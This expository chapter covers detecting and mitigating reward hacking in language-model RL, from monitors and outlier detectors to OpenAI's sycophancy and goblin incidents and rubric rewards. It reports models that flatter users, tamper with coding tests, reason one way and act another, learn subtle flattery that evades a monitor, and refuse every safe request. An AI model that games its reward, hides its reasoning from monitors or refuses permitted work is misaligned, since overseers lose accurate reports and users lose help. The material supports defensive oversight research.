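Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so some test prompts need to contain false suggestions. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) add a suggested diagnosis to patients' questions and make half of the suggestions incorrect.

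Spot checks find common habits much more easily than rare ones. A person who reads 100 random answers has a 95% chance of seeing a habit that affects 3% of them, but only a 10% chance if it affects one in 1,000. Reading the highest-scoring answers helps find rare exploits, because training is about to reinforce those answers.

In the earlier flattery example, flattering answers have no true value but score slightly higher than good ones. The table shows how the measurements fit together in an imaginary run of that example. The first judge ranks answers by true value, and the second ranks flattering answers above good ones, as the scorer does.

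| Checkpoint | Ordinary / good / flattering (%) | Average score | KL (nats) | Win rate, independent judge (%) | Win rate, biased judge (%) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85 / 10 / 5 | 1.25 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 60 / 32 / 8 | 1.64 | 0.20 | 59 | 62 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 2.15 | 0.77 | 62 | 77 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 2.60 | 1.49 | 44 | 89 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0 / 10 / 90 | 2.95 | 2.60 | 12 | 97 | 0.30 |

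The score rises throughout the run, but the win rate measured by the independent judge peaks at 62% at checkpoint 2 and then falls to 44%. This divergence shows overoptimization. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about 4 percentage points, so the rise from 59% to 62% could be chance, but the fall is too large to be explained that way.

Feature drift gives an earlier warning than the win rate here. By checkpoint 2, flattery is four times as common as at the start, but the win rate hasn't yet fallen. Drift alone doesn't prove harm, since good answers have also become five times as common. A win rate also ignores how much better or worse each answer is. At checkpoint 3, the policy loses more comparisons than it wins, yet its average true value is still higher than at the start.

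### Why the judge has to be independent

An overseer who relied on the biased judge would believe that the imaginary run kept improving to the end. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. The researchers trained one policy with an ordinary judge and another with a judge that gave extra reward for self-praise. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

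A judge from another developer is a sensible choice, but it may still share the scorer's biases. The overseer can check by giving the judge the edited pairs from the scorer's audit, which differ in only one feature. If the judge also prefers the flattering versions, the overseer can't use its win rates to detect a drift towards flattery.

The pattern in the table appears in real runs when the judge is suitable. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against ordinary reward models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the starting models. The win rates fell markedly late in training. A KL penalty prevented much of the decline but also limited the improvement.

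### Outliers inside the reward model

Judging every checkpoint is slow, and some detectors avoid it by looking at how a reward model represents the answers internally. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), proposed a reward model with a bottleneck. It condenses each answer into a short list of numbers, z, and must calculate the score from z alone. Training maximises

log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) − b × [KL(z of winner, bell curve) + KL(z of loser, bell curve)]

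The first term is the usual reward for predicting labellers' choices. The second penalizes the model for storing information about the answers, with a weight b that the developer chooses. Each z is drawn at random from a distribution, and that distribution's KL divergence from a standard bell curve measures how much z reveals about the answer. Ideally, z keeps only what helps to predict people's preferences.

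The 2024 detector groups the policy's answers into clusters of similar z. With n_i for the number of answers in cluster i and d_i for the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model,

Cluster Separation Index = sum over clusters of n_i × d_i

If 100 answers lie in a cluster 0.5 units from the nearest starting answer, the index is 50. If 20 of them move to a new cluster 6 units away, it rises to 160. Because the index is a sum, the overseer has to use the same number of answers each time.

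In a run on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. An ordinary reward model supplied the rewards and InfoRM only monitored the run, so a developer can use the detector without replacing the reward model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that detection is somewhat delayed and requires fresh answers to a test set.

Their 2025 paper replaces the clusters with a statistical test on each answer. It first calculates the mean and covariance matrix C of z over the starting model's answers. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is then

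D² = (z − mean)ᵀ × C⁻¹ × (z − mean)

This measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. Suppose z has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 0.5 on only the first number has a D² of 0.25, which is unremarkable. The same difference on only the second gives 25. If the starting answers follow a bell curve, 1% of them have a D² above 9.21. With that as its limit, the detector flags the second answer. The share of flagged answers is called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), and it should start near 1%.

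When Miao and colleagues trained policies against ordinary reward models, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Across all four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were much further from the mean than normal answers.

GPT-4's instructions listed excessive caution, irrelevant answers and wordy or repetitive text, so the results provide little evidence about flattery. The starting model in the flattery example already flatters 5% of the time, so flattering answers could fall within the normal range of z, and MOP might stay low even as they became dominant. An outlier could also be an unusually good answer that the starting model never produced. The method needs InfoRM's bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model were scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking.

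### Cheap detectors for long tasks

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it receives a reward, and having a large model read every record is expensive. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, by Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), uses a network with only 14 million parameters to convert an agent's reasoning, commands and terminal output into 128 numbers. A simple classifier then estimates from these numbers whether the agent cheated.

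On 690 test records, the detector, a small network, found 83% of the hacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A large language model acting as judge found 71% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers roughly estimate that the judge costs about a cent per record and the detector about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

A 5% false-alarm rate is still high when hacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 records contain a hack, the detector catches 83 of them and also flags 495 records without one, so only one flag in seven is correct. The output is more useful for choosing which records to read than for deciding which ones contain hacks.

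This detector needs labelled examples of hacking, but no scores for answer quality. The hacks in its training data came from agents told to cheat, and a policy that drifts into exploiting a preference scorer may look quite different. The detector also relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, the share of hacks it finds falls to 9%, or to 23% if it was trained on records with no reasoning.

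### Dating the start of exploitation

An overseer who finds an unwanted behavior needs to know when it began so they can choose a checkpoint to return to. Detectors are hard to test on this because in an ordinary training run nobody knows when the behavior began. Wang and colleagues solved this problem by planting the faults themselves.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following and health questions. A larger language model graded each answer against a written rubric, and a second judge looked for one planted feature:

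training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a specific format. The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. It never started using blessings in the instruction-following run or the format in the health run.

The researchers dated the start of exploitation using the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and how often the feature appeared among the highest-scoring answers. Since the bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, a gap of 0.1 means a fifth of the answers earned it. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and, for each pair, found the first step at which both signals reached their thresholds. They used the most common step as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest steps as the range.

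The detectors received only logs of the training step, prompt, answer, total score and rubric. The researchers' detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for searching and analysing the logs. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a habit that might explain the rising score, and counts how often the habit occurs. It then narrows down the step at which the habit began and checks some high-scoring answers. If the evidence doesn't support any explanation, it raises no alarm.

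The table lists the best version of RHDA, the best version of Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent), and a simpler monitor that examines each step separately.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
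| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Health, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |

RHDA's dates were off by 20 steps on average and Claude Code's by 33. Four of RHDA's six dates fell within the reference range, and its largest error came in the format run, where the habit developed slowly and the range is wide. The step-by-step monitor missed half of the cases, and showing it the scores as well didn't help. A single answer containing a favoured word looks normal, and the problem becomes clear only when that word keeps getting more common.

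These results show how well a detector can date the start of exploitation from a log that includes later answers. In a live run, the detector would probably raise the alarm after the date it reports, because it needs some evidence of exploitation first. The comparison also covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

The experiment offers some guidance on which habits to expect first. For each feature, the researchers used the first 60 steps to calculate

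odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

Features with ratios near 1 appeared early. Blessings in health answers had a ratio of 1.02 and began at step 68, while self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and began after step 450. This is probably because training reinforces a habit along with the good answers that contain it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could calculate the same ratio for features an audit has flagged.

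Once exploitation began, the habit's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the format run. An overseer who checks only every few hundred steps may therefore find the habit already widespread.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of hacking. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is about to do. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this by training three models on rewards that contradicted the stated task. One reward favoured answers over the word limit, another favoured choosing responses by Google's Gemini models when the trained model acted as a judge, and a third favoured code that failed some of its tests.

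By the end of training, the models hacked 87% of the time on average, but the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacked answers. In the length task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much. This mismatch between reasoning and answer arose from rewarding the wrong answers, as nobody had penalised the models for what they revealed in their reasoning. A stronger monitor helped only slightly, because the reasoning often contained no useful evidence.

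The paper's remedy requires a second training run. A language model compares high- and low-scoring answers from the first run and describes what the reward seems to favour. The second run includes this description in half of the prompts, and the policy learns to mention it when reasoning. Detection of hacked answers rose from 18% to 85%, though false alarms also increased for some correctly trained models. The policies still hacked 79% of the time, so the method mainly makes hacking easier to detect.

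### When the monitor's verdict changes the reward

If a monitor can recognise bad answers, it seems natural to penalise whatever it flags. With m(x, y) equal to 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, and w for the size of the penalty, the policy then maximises

r(x, y) − w × m(x, y)

The monitor is now part of the proxy reward, so training can exploit its errors as well as the scorer's. Suppose a monitor in the flattery example recognises blunt flattery but not subtle flattery, and each makes up half of the flattering answers before training. With a penalty of 1, blunt flattery earns 2, good answers earn 2.5 and subtle flattery earns 3. At beta = 0.1, the ideal policy flatters 97% of the time, and almost all of that flattery is subtle. The share of answers that the monitor flags falls from 2.5% to 0.004%, so an overseer who watched only the monitor would conclude that the penalty had worked.

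A monitor that misses half of all flattery at random does much better. Every flattering answer then has an average reward of 2.5, the same as a good answer, and flattery's share drops to a third. Both monitors catch half of the flattery at the start, but the policy can learn to exploit only the first monitor's errors.

Wong and colleagues found this difference when they trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems whose tests it could tamper with, using ten random seeds per setting. One monitor was a large language model that judged the answers, and another was a probe, a small classifier applied to Qwen's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when either monitor was used to penalize it. The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate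 before training.

The rewards help explain why the 90% monitor worked. A hacked solution earned 3.5 points and the penalty was 3, so hacking earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.25, after allowing for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, honest work earns more than hacking only if the monitor is more than about 83% accurate. If the policy could solve half of the problems, 75% accuracy would be enough. This fits another result from the study. Only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked on an easier set of problems, compared with all of them on the harder set.

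Accuracy before training did not reliably predict which language-model judge would work best. Four judges did about equally well on the initial test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The policy trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with the judge used in the main experiments. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped one and harmed another.

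How developers use the monitor's verdict also matters. Wong and colleagues compared a fixed penalty, a penalty that grows with the monitor's suspicion, and screening, which drops flagged answers from training. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but as penalties made up more of the reward, the policy's internal activity shifted more in ways that lowered the probe's accuracy. When the growing penalty had double weight, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers. Screening with a probe prevented the internal shift, though some hacking continued because the probe had always missed some kinds. Screening did not help when the monitor was a language-model judge.

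The team then applied these lessons to two other tasks. The policy could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis in medical chat, or by inventing facts in short biographies. The improved designs used a more sensitive threshold and easier problems, plus either a stronger judge or screening by the probe. The table gives the percentage-point change in the hacking rate compared with no monitor.

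| Task | Monitor | Basic penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

Well-designed monitors can evidently improve training. The probe did badly on biographies because it detected 68% of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those the policy eventually produced. All the experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already understood, which made it much easier to build a monitor and check whether it worked.

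The same problem affects InfoRM's detector. The 2025 paper also subtracts an answer's Mahalanobis distance from its reward, then cites the resulting low MOP as evidence of less hacking. Because training directly reduces the distance that MOP measures, a low value is no longer independent evidence. The GPT-4 comparisons, which also favour the method, are more convincing.

An overseer can keep one monitor out of the reward and use it only to raise alarms. The coding runs had 400 steps with 256 answers each, so a monitor in the reward could influence training through 102,400 verdicts. A separate monitor that helps the overseer choose among ten checkpoints influences one decision. But this separation gives partial protection at best. After Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The random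 sample for human spot checks should therefore include answers that every monitor has passed.

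## Two OpenAI cases: flattery and goblins

OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits that ChatGPT learned from its training rewards. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users, and from late 2025 newer models kept mentioning goblins. In both cases, people reading the answers noticed something odd before the company's automated tests detected it.

### An update that users liked

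OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Developers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model before launch. Training used several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The weights on these rewards shaped the model's behaviour.

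The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

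OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can still fail when combined. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.6. The honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher with both. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the ideal policy at beta = 0.1 flatters 1.8% of the time with one change and 88% with both.

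OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the existing one, and the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.

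The A/B test was not independent of the training. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up could do well on the test without giving better answers.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but they give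 different impressions of how specific the warning was.

OpenAI launched the update because of the good user results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

### Withdrawing the update

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

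OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the late-March version, GG, one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. Since GG predated the April update, the new thumbs reward cannot have been the only source of flattery. User approval had probably influenced earlier versions too. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons.

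After the rollback, OpenAI changed its launch checks in several ways:

- It began adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.
- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a launch, even if the A/B results are good and the evidence is only qualitative.
- Spot checks and interactive testing carry more weight in launch decisions.
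- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, but that figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new checks.

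### Finding the source of the goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI used a separate reward to train its models to adopt this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the goblins to that reward.

The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked the team to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming, but staff and users noticed a larger one after GPT-5.4 launched.

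This time the team checked which conversations contained the words. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If the word had become popular online, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward stood out among the reward signals: it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

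That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the gap in scores. It is also weaker evidence than a test that changes only the creature word, because answers with goblins may be more playful in other ways. The reward might have favoured playfulness in general, and goblins might have become common as a result. The Nerdy reward would be the source of the habit whether it favoured goblins or playfulness, but the two cases might need different repairs.

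OpenAI does not explain how it built this reward. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions no evaluators. The score may have come from a network trained on comparisons or from a language model following instructions. The matched comparison works either way because it uses only the outputs and their scores.

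### How the habit outlived its reward

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though they started from a lower level without the prompt. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can change the other.

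Later training data could spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which another model learns to imitate them. If the reward has made creature metaphors common, some end up in the examples. The next model learns the metaphors by imitation, even without the reward, and its outputs may be used to train its successor. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

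OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the team found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. As quoted by Mother Jones, it banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction hides the habit without changing the model's parameters.

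Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads. They used supervised fine-tuning to make Qwen3-4B mention goblins when its system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The model mentioned them in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. When they trained a model under a "Playful Mentor" prompt instead, the habit stayed mostly within that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

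The Playful Mentor result differs from OpenAI's result with its playful Nerdy prompt, perhaps because OpenAI used reinforcement learning. But the result for the ordinary prompt supports OpenAI's concern about reused examples. Goblin-filled answers could do much more damage if developers reuse them without the Nerdy prompt. Zhao and colleagues also found that goblin training without any system prompt made the effects of later goblin training spread much more widely to other prompts. The average gap between the trained prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

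### Tracing a habit back to a reward

The two investigations suggest a procedure for an overseer who has found an unwanted habit:

1. **Locate where it concentrates.** Compare its frequency across system prompts, topics, product features and model versions. A program can count goblins, but flattery needs a judge and test prompts with false suggestions.
2. **Compare the scores of matched outputs.** Collect several outputs for each training prompt, separate those with the habit from those without it, and compare their average scores. Then edit the habit out of some outputs and score them again, as in the counterfactual tests described earlier.
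3. **Examine each reward separately.** If a style reward gives the habit 0.4 extra points and a helpfulness reward takes away 0.3, the total rises by only 0.1. If the style reward applies to just 2.5% of prompts, its average effect over all prompts is only 0.01 points.
4. **Remove the cause.** Drop the faulty reward, lower its weight or retrain the scorer. Then resume policy training from a checkpoint that doesn't have the habit.
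5. **Clean the data.** Search for related habits as well, and read some examples before deleting them, since a word such as "frog" may be legitimate.
6. **Test the next model.** Measure the habit before launch, both under the prompt where it began and under ordinary prompts.

Filtering out examples of a trait does not always stop a model from learning it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model with a hidden trait answers generic prompts, and a keyword filter and a language-model judge remove every answer that mentions or hints at the trait. Fine-tuning another model on the remaining answers can still pass on the trait, though this works better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours. Deleting every example with a goblin might therefore not fully remove the preference for goblins.

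Reading the data may not reveal the problem either. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of training on 64 datasets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Ye's team had searched for datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary data are probably less risky. But filtering out the words doesn't prove that the habit is gone. The surest evidence comes from training a model on the filtered data and testing it for the habit.

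### Which controls could have caught the faults

OpenAI has not reported rerunning either case with different controls, so any claim that a particular control would have caught the fault is only an inference.

For flattery, the most promising control is a sycophancy test on the combined update, since separate tests of its parts could miss their joint effect. Before using the thumbs reward in training, the overseer could have used it to score pairs of honest and flattering answers. Comparing its rankings with the primary reward's would also have helped. If the primary reward was restraining flattery, the two should have disagreed most about flattering answers, and a person could have read those answers first. The expert testers did notice something, and a rule requiring a targeted test after such a warning might have been enough to delay the launch.

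The goblins would have been harder to catch before training, because an auditor would have had to think of checking for creature words or run an automated search under the Nerdy prompt. Tracking unusual words during training looks more practical, but it needs a large sample. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and the rate then rises by 175%. A test of 500 answers would contain only 0.14 mentions on average after the rise. In 100,000 answers, the average would go from 10 to about 28, which is easy to detect. Training already produces that many outputs, so the overseer can search those.

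An ordinary KL penalty would probably have done little to stop the goblin mentions. With the same starting frequency and beta = 0.1, if answers that mention goblins scored half a point higher, they would rise to about 1.5% of all answers. If nothing else about the answers changed, the KL divergence would be only 0.06 nats, and the penalty 0.006 points.

A penalty aimed at answers without the Nerdy prompt might have contained the habit better. Zhao and colleagues penalised their model for departing from its original answers when it had no system prompt. Goblin mentions outside the training prompt fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under it rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In a separate reinforcement learning test on coding problems, a similar penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. Neither experiment used a Nerdy reward, so it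 is uncertain how well this would have worked for OpenAI.

Capping extreme scores is the least promising control, because flattery and creature words could both spread if responses containing them scored modestly higher than others, even with every score below the cap. OpenAI does say that it gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but it has not published the score distributions for either case.

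## Replacing implicit judgment with written criteria

Caps, KL penalties and retraining all leave a scorer's standards unwritten. Developers can instead write the standards down as criteria that anyone can read and object to. They can use these criteria to label training data, to add rules to a learned score, or to grade answers directly. In each case, a language model usually decides whether an answer meets the criteria.

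### Labels from a constitution

A constitution is a fixed list of principles that applies to every prompt. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model uses a principle to choose between two answers. The developer then trains an ordinary reward model on these choices. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution as a prior over criteria, fixed before the prompt is known, and a rubric as the version adapted to one prompt.

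People can read the constitution, but not the reward model trained on labels produced with it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) points out that principles such as choosing the less harmful answer also leave the labelling model to decide what counts as harm. Pan and colleagues mention that such a model can favour its own writing and answers in a particular position. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to pander to the AI judge.

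Details in written guidelines can get lost on the way to the reward model, even when people do the labelling. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI gave experienced annotators detailed safety guidelines and trained a reward model on their ratings. A policy trained with that reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Nobody had written a rule in favour of refusing safe requests, but the guidelines hadn't specified how often annotators should include a refusal as a bad answer to a safe request, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The team discovered the problem only after training a policy.

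### Recovering principles from existing choices

Inverse Constitutional AI, one of the methods in Shan and Shao's survey, works back from people's choices to written principles. A language model reads pairs of answers along with the choices people made between them, and proposes principles that could explain those choices. The developer keeps the principles that best help a judge reproduce the choices. An overseer could apply the same method to a reward model's choices to get a readable guess at its standards.

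A list of principles extracted from labellers' choices may describe those choices without explaining them, as many of RewardExplainer's explanations did. If labellers mostly chose the longer answers, "prefer thorough answers" would fit their choices whether or not they cared about thoroughness. Extraction also turns labellers' biases into principles, which can be useful because an overseer who finds "agree with the user" on the list can delete it before training on the rest.

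### Rules added to a learned score

Mu and colleagues avoid the loss of detail by applying their rules directly while the policy trains. They break a safety policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology". A grader, itself a language model, estimates the probability that each one is true. The policy then earns

total reward = r(x, y) + sum over i of w_i × phi_i(x, y)

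where r is the ordinary learned score, phi_i is one of the grader's probabilities and w_i is its weight. The rules determine which answers should rank above others, and the team fits the weights to those rankings. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a))

Suppose the learned scorer gives 2 points to an answer with forbidden instructions and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The loss is 2.5, and it reaches zero once the rules add 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the other answer.

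The method needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions. It also needs a capable grader, since accuracy on the propositions was 44% for the smallest model tested and 94% for the largest. The table shows how human evaluators judged three policies without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Training data or reward | No unsafe content (%) | No refusal of safe requests (%) | F1 |
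|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. A developer who cares more about avoiding unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human ratings.

### A rubric for each prompt

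Rules for refusals apply to thousands of prompts, but what makes a medical answer good depends on the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge marks each criterion as met (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0), and the reward is

(sum over j of w_j × c_j) / (sum over j of w_j)

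One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended dose is about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is risky.

The table applies the published rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation. Answer B uses the patient's data to calculate 780 mEq step by step, then recommends giving all of it, with no warning. The first set of weights comes from the published example. The team assigned the second set by category (essential, important, optional or pitfall) for training with this formula.

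| Criterion | Example weight | Training weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 4 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Reads the base deficit as a reason for caution | 2 | 0.3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
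| Doesn't ignore the risk of overcorrection | 1 | 0.9 | Yes | No |

With the example weights, A gets 10 of 23 points (43%) and B gets 11 (48%). With the training weights, A gets 49% and B gets 45%. The weights therefore determine whether the policy learns to recommend the risky dose. A doctor who reads the table can see what went wrong and make the dose criterion compulsory, which would be impossible with only a score of 1.7.

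The evidence for hand-picked weights is weak. In one test, policies scored 37.2% on medical questions with the full rubrics and 38.8% when the category labels were removed. The best version overall also drops the formula and has the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which is somewhat less transparent.

Adding up points also hides differences. An answer with only the correct formula and an answer with only the safe dose both get 5 points out of 23. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from exam design, whose standard form is

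P(criterion met) = sigmoid(a × (quality − b))

Here b is how difficult the criterion is and a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and criteria that separate answers well count for more. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this weighting raised the average score on four sets of rubrics by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. But the weights come from another learned network, so an overseer will find them harder to dispute than a list of points.

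### How rubrics compare with learned scorers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) offers the most direct comparison of written criteria with learned reward models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read answers of varying quality to 130,000 real user instructions, then wrote a checklist for each instruction based on the ways the answers failed. The same model graded each answer on each item, and short programs checked countable requirements, such as the use of a keyword. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of answers, using either the checklists or a learned reward model to pick the better answer in each pair.

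| Test | Before training | Skywork, 27 billion parameters | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, whole prompt (%) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met (%) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
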